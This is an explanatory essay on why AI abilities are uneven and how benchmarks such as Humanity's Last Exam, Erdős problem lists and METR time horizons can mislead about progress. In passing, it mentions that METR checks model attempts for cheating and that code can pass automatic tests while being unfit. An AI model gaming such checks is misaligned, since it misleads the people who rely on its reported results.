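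Training a model on final results can also leave it unreliable at the intermediate steps. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines a small artificial task in which a network had to predict the next board in a series. To predict well, the network had to add up some numbers on the current board. It learned to do this, but unreliably, which explained part of its uneven performance. Researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires in a large model, so nobody can say how common this problem is.

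If training does make abilities more uneven, the effect should be visible in test scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor, a single number per model that accounts for most of the differences between models across several tests. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The drop looks like specialisation, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and Krakauer calls the results provisional. By the later period, models were also scoring near the maximum on some of the tests, which by itself weakens correlations.

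Epoch AI finds that AI abilities are more unified, with a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, hardly lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. It cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures, because a much newer model is better at almost everything. Even a perfect correlation would not show that AI is becoming less uneven. Suppose each new model gains ten points in mathematics and one point in planning. The two scores would be perfectly correlated, but the gap between them would widen with each model.

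### Knowledge that nobody writes down

A model can only use information it has access to. Toner says a code base is the ideal case, since it is already text and a user can paste all of it in. She contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown. The colleague deals with several awkward web portals and guidance documents, some of them out of date, and has to know which official can grant an exception and whether that person prefers a call or an email. An AI system that mastered all this would have to start again at another university.

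Laboratory work is similar. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds his own parts, finds that they don't quite work and builds others. A senior scientist could advise him over a video call, so by a common definition the advice is a purely mental task. But the advice is useful because the scientist has spent decades handling equipment.

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, relates AI's uneven abilities to the "sim-to-real gap" in robotics, the difference between a simulation and the real world. The company Figure trained a robot to walk with years' worth of simulated practice, completed in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. The method works less well for many other tasks. Lee applies the idea to professions such as law, architecture and sales, which AI doesn't seem close to transforming the way it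 is transforming programming.

This obstacle is partly a lack of access. Companies can make some unwritten knowledge available to AI systems by recording more of what employees do and giving the systems accounts on the portals employees use. Relationships may take longer. Toner notes that AI can already build rapport with one person by text, but running a video meeting of people with competing interests, whose trust a manager has earned over years, is a different skill.

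She adds that opponents also make AI abilities uneven. A scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed, but a customer-service agent on the open web meets people who want to trick it, and a military system faces an enemy with strong reasons to do the same. Better AI may not be enough in these adversarial settings, because the attackers improve too.

### Models learn little on the job

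New employees make mistakes, but after six months they usually know the job. A language model mostly stays the same after its release, except that people can supply it with notes and documents. Patel called this "a huge bottleneck" in June 2025. He has since come to expect superintelligence sooner, but in November 2026 he still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive at work.

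The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, but this is hard. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?") summarises a September 2026 discussion among three AI researchers. One of them, Charlie O'Neill, said that when engineers keep making small updates to fit a model to one company, after a few hundred updates it starts to lose general abilities it had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of giving the model examples to copy, changes the model less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

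The researchers expect the problem to shrink as companies release updated models every week, then every day and eventually every hour. With hourly updates, the difference from continuous learning would largely vanish. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took part, still thinks AI may surpass the best human experts at all mental work on a computer within three or four years.

### Moravec's paradox

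Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why a toddler's skills are harder to build into machines than an adult's reasoning. Animals have been seeing, moving and avoiding obstacles for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large, refined parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people have little brain machinery for it and find it hard. Catching a ball feels easy because the brain does the necessary computation unconsciously. How hard a task feels is therefore a bad guide to how much computation it needs, and a list of AI's remaining weaknesses based on what people find difficult will leave out much of what is hard to build.

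Seeing and walking are both ancient skills, so the rapid gains in computer vision and Figure's walking robot count against the evolutionary explanation. Both had plentiful practice material, in the form of photographs or simulated steps. The internet holds a great deal of text but very little recorded experience of how a wet plate feels in the hand. On this reading, evolution explains why people find these skills effortless, but machines still lack many of them because data is scarce. That shortage is easier to fix than the lack of several hundred million years of evolution.

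Beren Millidge, another participant in the September discussion, suspects autonomy may be a second case of the paradox. People set themselves goals, judge the results and choose new goals all day without thinking it remarkable. An AI system that improved itself would have to do this for long periods without going off course.

### A shrinking average can hide a gap that stays

Even if all of these causes are temporary, the conclusion about "nearly every task" would fail if some gaps close much later than others. An average is a poor way to detect such delays.

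Suppose AI starts 50 points behind people on each of ten types of task, then reaches parity on nine and makes no progress on the tenth. The average gap falls from 50 points to 5, but the worst gap is still 50. By a measure like that of Morris and colleagues, AI has also become more jagged, because the standard deviation of the gaps has risen from 0 to 15 points.

AI abilities can also be uneven within one type of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if its errors are clustered and users can't tell where.

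A second example has only one task, on which the gap shrinks at every step and never closes. Let the gap after t periods be

gap = 10 + 40 × 2^(−t)

It starts at 50 and falls to 30, 20 and 15. Each period halves the part above 10, so the gap gets as close to 10 as one likes but never goes below it. Early results would hardly distinguish this from a gap that shrinks by a third each period and heads for zero:

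| Period | Gap that levels off at 10 | Gap that shrinks by a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

In the first three periods, the two differ by at most about three points, which is within the error of many benchmarks. No one could tell from those results alone whether AI would reach parity.

These examples show that a task could behave like the tenth type and that a gap could have a floor, but they give no reason to believe that any real task or gap does. That would take evidence about particular abilities, and some of this evidence favours a delay over a lasting gap. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave six Gemini models the same kind of algebra problem in words and in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 61.5% on the worded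 version and 28.2% on the pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on both.

Progress was slower at spotting what is missing from a picture, where scores rose from 53% to 80% over the six models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call this kind of ability largely stagnant and suspect a limit in how the models are designed. But most of the rise came in the last three models, which would be odd if the limit were fundamental. The test has only 49 items, so the margins of error are wide. The team also scaled these tests against other models instead of people, so the results can't establish that AI has matched humans either.

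The other reply is that AI may not need to close every gap to change the world. If the first example is changed so that AI ends up 50 points ahead on nine types of task and still 50 behind on the tenth, it is 40 points ahead on average. The tenth type holds up the rest only if it is a bottleneck task, one that the other work has to wait for. Morris and colleagues themselves think highly jagged systems could transform society long before AI is competent at everything. They single out strength in coding and AI research because it could speed up AI's own development. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), argues that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels only in the laboratory would stop such a process.

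### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In his November 2026 debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he traced their disagreement to one mechanism. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research, probably in 2027, and then to improve so fast that its present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, disappear. That would require AI systems to keep finding better methods with a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data. Each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, over many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks this could happen, but that the evidence so far doesn't justify much confidence in it.

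This disagreement is about speed, and it fits well with the causes of unevenness. Better software alone can't speed up progress on the weak areas much if that progress depends on gathering data, building robots and learning from real workplaces. But if better software can make up for the missing data, Kokotajlo's forecast becomes more plausible, and most of the causes above become weaker reasons to expect AI abilities to stay uneven.

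Erdil's own record gives some reason for caution. When he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the podcast in April 2025, Patel summed up their view as AGI being another three decades away, or about 2055. AGI and full automation may not be quite the same, but Erdil's forecast seems to have moved roughly 15 years earlier in 19 months. It is now closer to the forecasts of the people he disagrees with, though still far from them.

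Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of AI chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to produce models that are dramatically different in kind.

### What each position predicts

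Much of what will happen in the next year fits both positions. Both expect higher average scores and more solved problems in mathematics. The useful evidence is where the predictions differ:

| What to watch | If AI is catching up on nearly everything | If abilities stay uneven |
|---|---|---|
| The worst gaps on a broad, fixed list of tasks | They shrink soon after the average does | They stay large or level off while the average falls |
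| Tasks that no program can mark | They improve along with mathematics and code | They improve mainly where companies pay for special data and graders |
| Months of work in one job | The AI learns the job as an employee would | People keep having to supply the context and correct the same errors |
| Physical and social work | It follows mental work within a few years | It lags by a decade or more |

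Some of the forecasts also have dates. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. He will be wrong if experts are still clearly ahead in even one important field at the end of 2030. Lee predicts that AI will not massively disrupt professions outside software in 2027 or 2028. If it does, the sim-to-real gap was smaller than he thought. A lack of disruption would be harder to interpret, because employers can be slow to adopt a tool that already works.

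Toner's position is the hardest to test because she gives no date. The fairest check is to name the weak areas now and measure them every year with the same tasks and human baseline. If the areas she listed in 2025 match human performance within two or three years of mathematics doing so, the unevenness was real but brief. If those areas barely improve while new models keep excelling at whatever companies train them on, she was right, at least for the period people now have to plan for.

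## Whether a list of unsolved tasks is a fair measure of progress

A yearly check on AI's weak areas is only as good as the list of tasks it uses. Most such lists come from people who were looking for things AI can't do, and how they looked affects what the list shows. Some asked experts for hard questions and threw out the ones that models could answer. Some collected problems that nobody had solved. Others looked for simple tasks on which a failure would be surprising, as in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). A few started from human work and picked tasks by occupation or industry.

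### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known list of the first kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. The two organisations and a consortium of contributors describe how they made it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions, with a $500,000 prize pool as an incentive. Each question needed a single short answer that a quick web search wouldn't turn up. One is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

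Before submitting a question, the expert had to try it on several frontier models. If the question had an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Expert reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates, and 2,500 questions make up the public exam.

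The organisers published the first six scores below. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the score for Gemini 3.1, the leader in April 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives the score for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools.

| Model | Did the organisers filter questions with it? | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
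| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | No | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 46.9% |

Several stronger models have come out since Claude Opus 4.7, so the best score is probably higher by now.

The filter guaranteed that scores would start low. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on HLE but 88.7% on MMLU, according to Lee, and both tests cover a wide range of academic subjects. HLE's questions are harder, but they were also selected because GPT-4o and a few similar models had just failed them. The organisers call the low scores "partially by design". The 2.7% is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-4o would fail on expert questions in general.

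Filtering also makes some later rise in scores likely, even if models don't improve. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions, and which ones the first can answer is unrelated to which ones the second can. If the organisers remove every question the first model gets right, it scores 0% on the remaining 400. The second can still answer 60% of them, so it looks far better even though the two are equally good. A model that failed a question once may also get it right by luck on a second try, which is why even the models used for filtering scored above zero.

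For HLE, this effect seems to have been small. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet weren't used to filter the questions, but they scored about the same as o1, which was. Apparently the models of that period mostly failed on the same questions. Filtering also can't explain why scores rose from about 8% to almost 47% across successive models that weren't used for filtering. Most of that rise is probably real progress, unless later models had seen the questions.

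### Wrong answers in the key

A filter of this kind also concentrates mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes as one that AI can't solve. If experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 good questions and hardly any bad ones. That leaves 190 good questions and about 50 bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers then have to find the bad ones among questions that are hard even for specialists.

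HLE has many such errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. Some questions also had more than one defensible answer. For example, one metal fatigue calculation required a standard number of stress cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is just as common.

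Those 99 questions aren't a random sample of the exam, because all were text-only and needed several steps of reasoning to reach an exact answer. But the organisers' own audit suggests a similar rate. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The research organisation FutureHouse had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. The organisers reply that some objections disappear once several experts have looked at a question, for instance because one of them knows of a decades-old paper that settles it.

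If about 15% of HLE's answer key is wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score around 85%, and Claude Opus 4.7 already has more than half of the marks realistically available. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the key, dropped faulty questions, and gave 79 of the physics questions to three models from 2026, which answered 65% correctly. Voss reports that human experts are still more than 40 points ahead of the best AI on the full exam. That would put the experts at 87% or higher, which is hard to reconcile with how often experts dispute the key. Nobody is an expert in all of HLE's subjects, so AI can only be compared with a panel of specialists, each answering questions in their own field.

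### Fixed and refreshed lists

The length of a list also depends on whether anyone adds to it. Suppose a list has 200 unsolved tasks and AI solves 60% of the remaining ones each year. If nobody adds any, 80 are left after one year and 32 after two. If people add 120 new hard tasks each year, the list stays at 200, because AI also solves 120 a year, and if they add 180, it grows.

| Year | Nothing added | 120 added a year | 180 added a year |
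|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 80 | 200 | 260 |
| 2 | 32 | 200 | 284 |
| 3 | 13 | 200 | 294 |

AI solves the same share of tasks each year in all three columns. If people add *a* tasks a year, next year's list has 0.4 times as many tasks as this year's, plus *a*. The list settles at *a*/0.6 tasks, whatever its starting length. In the long run, the length of a refreshed list mostly depends on how quickly people think of new tasks.

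The list of 200 would not show this progress, although AI had solved 360 tasks from it in three years. Someone who watched only the fixed list might conclude that AI had almost nothing left to learn, when it had only dealt with the tasks people thought of three years earlier. The simplest remedy is to record when each task joined the list and report how much of each year's batch remains. Even then, the solving rate will tend to fall as a batch ages because the easier tasks are solved first, so a slowdown on the last 32 tasks needn't mean that AI progress has slowed.

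The website erdosproblems.com, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, is a real example. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, reports that between September 2025 and 17 October 2026 the number of resolved problems on the site rose by 224, to 576, while the number of unresolved ones went from 640 to 645. The unresolved count barely changed because mathematicians and AI systems resolved 177 open problems and the site gained about 176 new open ones, according to Willems' monthly figures. The rest of the increase in resolved problems came mostly from problems that already had a solution when they were added.

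A list can also shrink for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems went from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but someone had only just found or verified the old solution.

Bloom has since helped to make a fixed list, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* by Adamczewski and Bloom. He chose the most interesting and difficult of 652 open problems, and the ones he chose became 68 conjectures. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. With repeated attempts and over $220,000 of computing, GPT-6 Astra resolved five in total.

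Here too, the selection lowers the score. Plenty of people had already tried AI on the problems on Bloom's website, so his 68 conjectures come from those left unsolved. But the total is public, so nobody can quietly drop the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies usually give "a numerator without a denominator" by announcing successes without saying how many problems they tried.

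OpenAI did disclose how many problems its model attempted for the results it released in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Another 27% of the 372 settled special cases.

### Counting solved problems in mathematics

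A fairer list would come from people who weren't thinking about AI. The nearest thing to one is in mathematics, where djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. AI solved some of the 32 alone, and people solved others with a lot of help from AI.

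*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after they are proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 21 of 100 problems in 34 years and about a third of one problem in six months. The estimate is rough, because AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns of several biases. But even if the half-life is wrong by a factor of ten, 32 solutions in six months is far outside the historical range.

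djbinder found no evidence that AI has mostly been finding counterexamples, which a computer can search for by trying huge numbers of cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 October results, a similar share.

This is much better evidence than a rising HLE score. Mathematicians wrote about these problems because they found them important, so nobody had filtered the list by what models could do. The problems were also famous, so AI wasn't just solving ones that people had neglected.

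Even so, published problems attract many more attempts than questions that exist only in a mathematician's head, because anyone can give them to a chatbot. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes how easy it has become to paste in a published conjecture, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two. AI may therefore be solving listed problems faster than it is taking over the rest of mathematical research.

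Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, objects to treating a field as a list. The October results made little difference to the main problems of the Langlands programme, a large web of conjectures about number theory. Calegari argues that even if AI had solved all of those problems, it would not have "solved number theory", just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

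The count is even weaker evidence of progress in other kinds of work. A nurse deciding which patient to see first doesn't start with an exact problem statement or produce a proof that a computer could check.

### Tasks that are easy to score

Test makers prefer tasks they can mark easily and without dispute. HLE's organisers banned open-ended questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of open problems, includes only those whose solutions a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that this excludes most of research mathematics, where the goal is usually to prove a general statement.

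Since AI improves fastest where a computer can grade the answers, this bias makes AI look closer to matching people across all work than it is. Lee expects the problem to get worse as tasks get longer. In a project that lasts months, the goal may change, and people may disagree at the end about whether the work was good.

Test makers have responded partly by extending what a computer can mark. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This lets the test include general proofs, but it can understate a model's ability, because the model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it into Lean. The First Proof project used expert referees instead. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it needed thirty of them to judge 39 submissions on ten problems, and the organisers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

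A third response is to test models on work that somebody needed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that top its index of benchmark scores.

### Questions that leak

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text that companies train models on. A model can then repeat an answer it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test by itself and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of it. It gets full marks on that tenth and 40% on the rest, so it scores 46%. This leakage almost always makes AI look better than it is, and the effect can grow as more copies of the questions circulate.

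HLE's organisers list the scores of models released after the exam separately for this reason. They also keep some questions private, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones has probably seen some of the public ones. Keeping questions private isn't a permanent solution, though, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's computers. The organisers also plan a version called HLE-Rolling, with new questions added regularly. That helps against leakage but makes scores from different years harder to compare, unless the organisers publish results for each batch.

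Unsolved problems protect better against memorisation because no solution is known yet. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that a model may still rely on papers that contain most of an argument, and it can be hard to tell how much of a proof is new. Once someone solves one of the 68 conjectures, the proof can enter the training data of later models. The two suggest dropping solved problems when testing those models and comparing all models on the ones that remain.

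### Counting every task as one

Most lists count a trivial task and an important one equally. This usually exaggerates progress, because AI tends to solve the minor tasks first. Suppose a job has ten tasks. Nine of them take 2% of the working week each, and the tenth takes 82%. An AI that can do the nine can do 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the work.

The Erdős problems vary this much too. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the ones AI solved were obscure, and that the solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. A few were famous problems on which mathematicians had published numerous papers. Counting every problem equally can also understate an achievement. The Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, counts as only one of djbinder's 32.

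HLE weights each subject by its number of questions, and mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. A model that scored 80% in mathematics and 30% in everything else would get about 50% overall. If the eight subject groups had equal weight, the same model would get 36%. Since mathematics is one of AI's strongest subjects, HLE's mix of questions probably raises its overall score.

Test makers have tried several ways to set weights deliberately. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says mathematicians sort its open problems into tiers by how significant a solution would be. ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, combining AI models' judgements of pairs of problems. It publishes the ranking in dated editions and keeps resolved problems at their original rank, so later readers can see the list as it was before AI solved them. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's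 October results included apparent proofs of 90 of the 500.

Outside mathematics, the choice of weights is more contentious. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. They think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as some other benchmarks do, and they deliberately leave out government and real estate. Their selection makes sense for comparing frontier models, but it is the wrong one for judging whether AI is catching up on nearly every task, because it omits fields where AI is likely to make less difference.

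### What a trustworthy list would look like

A trustworthy list would start from a broad sample of what people do, including unpaid work, and its makers would choose the tasks before testing any model on them. Several experts would attempt each task independently, which would expose faulty questions and provide a human baseline. Tasks that only people can judge would stay on the list, even though judging them is expensive.

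The makers would keep the first batch fixed and publish later batches separately, keeping part of each secret. They would report every attempt, including failures, and its cost. They would also weight the results in more than one way, for example by working hours and by economic value, so that readers could see whether the conclusion depended on the weights.

None of the lists above has all of these features. *FrontierMath Erdős* has a fixed set of tasks, a known denominator and reliable marking, but it covers a small part of one field. HLE covers far more subjects and has a private set, but its questions were chosen because models failed them. A claim about "nearly every task" needs a broad sample more than any other feature. A score of 90% on tasks chosen for being hard, famous or easy to mark doesn't show what share of all human tasks AI can do.

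## What the length of tasks AI can finish does and does not show

A time horizon measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, usually at a 50% success rate, rather than by the number of tasks. METR, which devised the measure, published its first chart of time horizons in March 2025, and the chart is now some of the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

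### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite of tasks that METR used until May 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets from these tasks to a time horizon:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person's hour and another's four hours make two hours.
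2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff check for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty.
4. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

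The curve has the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the numbers work. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The formula gives 80% when (t/h)^k is a quarter, so

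k = ln 4 / ln(719/70) ≈ 0.6

The model's chance on an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes, is then

p(480) = 1 / (1 + (480/719)^0.6) ≈ 0.56

A model with a 12-hour horizon has only a 56% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working day. Raising its reliability from 50% to 80% requires tasks about a tenth as long. Taken literally, the formula puts the model's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

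A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern limits how much a second attempt helps. If a third of the tasks are certain successes, a third are certain failures and the rest are coin tosses, a second attempt raises the success rate from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if every task were a coin toss.

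The same pattern shows up across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if each attempt were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%.

The curve also can't explain why success falls as tasks get longer. A model might run some risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, or longer tasks might be more likely to contain something it can't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that time-horizon curves don't determine the rate at which agents fail within a task, and that researchers need repeated runs of the same task to estimate it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and one in which success decays exponentially with human time to results on a set of mathematics problems. The two curves ranked the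 models almost identically and gave horizons of roughly the same size, so a good fit is weak evidence for either explanation.

### How fast time horizons are growing

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By May 2026 the leading models were close to the limit of the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since tested models on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that have checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

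METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was that horizons doubled every seven months. The two rates soon lead to very different forecasts:

| Time after November 2026 | Horizon if it doubles every 3.6 months | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 1 year | 272 hours | 89 hours |
| 2 years | about 2,740 hours | 291 hours |

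A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Two years of growth at the faster rate would take the horizon well past a year of human work, while the slower rate would take it to about seven weeks.

The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. When METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks with the 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks changed the estimated time horizons of the same models, lowering those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 89 days, shorter than the latest figure. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, but this calculation is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

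*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the Time Horizon 1.1 results, put growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power spent on reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so once that share was large. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026.

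### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. METR finds that when AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. A task that takes a person 27 hours might take an agent an afternoon.

Stringing short tasks together doesn't make a long one either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people, or 1,000 copies of a model, could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

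METR timed skilled people who were new to the task. An established employee knows the code, remembers last month's decisions and knows whom to ask. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. On that reading, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what someone with years in the job does in a day.

Even with that correction, the number applies mainly to software. *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a satirical essay, illustrates this by applying METR's method to Microsoft Excel. On the essay's 23 tasks, Excel has an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours, more than double the roughly three hours of Claude Mythos Preview, then the best model on METR's chart. Its 50% horizon is 54 working weeks, because a person without a computer would need that long for calculations that a spreadsheet does instantly. That doesn't mean Excel can do a year of office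 work. The comparison is unfair to METR, whose tasks are far more varied than spreadsheet sums, but it shows that a time horizon means little without a description of the tasks behind it.

### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. The instructions are complete, a program can mark the result, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. To see how much this matters, METR listed 16 ways tasks can be messy and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. In METR's original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks this finding should have been the headline.

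That 30% is out of date, since it comes from models of early 2025 and earlier. But METR found a similar problem with marking in follow-up work, where agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. The November 2026 tasks include more open-ended ones, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker on work that takes judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also argues that horizons measured inside AI companies are far shorter than METR's.

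METR also looked for this trend in other domains and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A time horizon three orders of magnitude shorter than 27 hours would be about a minute and a half.

A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. If horizons grow at the same rate in every domain, a domain that far behind would lag by three years at 3.6 months per doubling, or by almost six years at seven months. This is one estimate of how long AI's abilities might stay uneven, but Epoch AI's results leave open whether growth is equally fast in the weak domains.

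In some domains the method works poorly, because the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two examples. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study led by Matthias Mertens found that human time also predicted AI success poorly on a broad range of workplace tasks. A single time horizon isn't very informative in such cases, since a model may fail at a two-minute task and succeed at a two-hour one.

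### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

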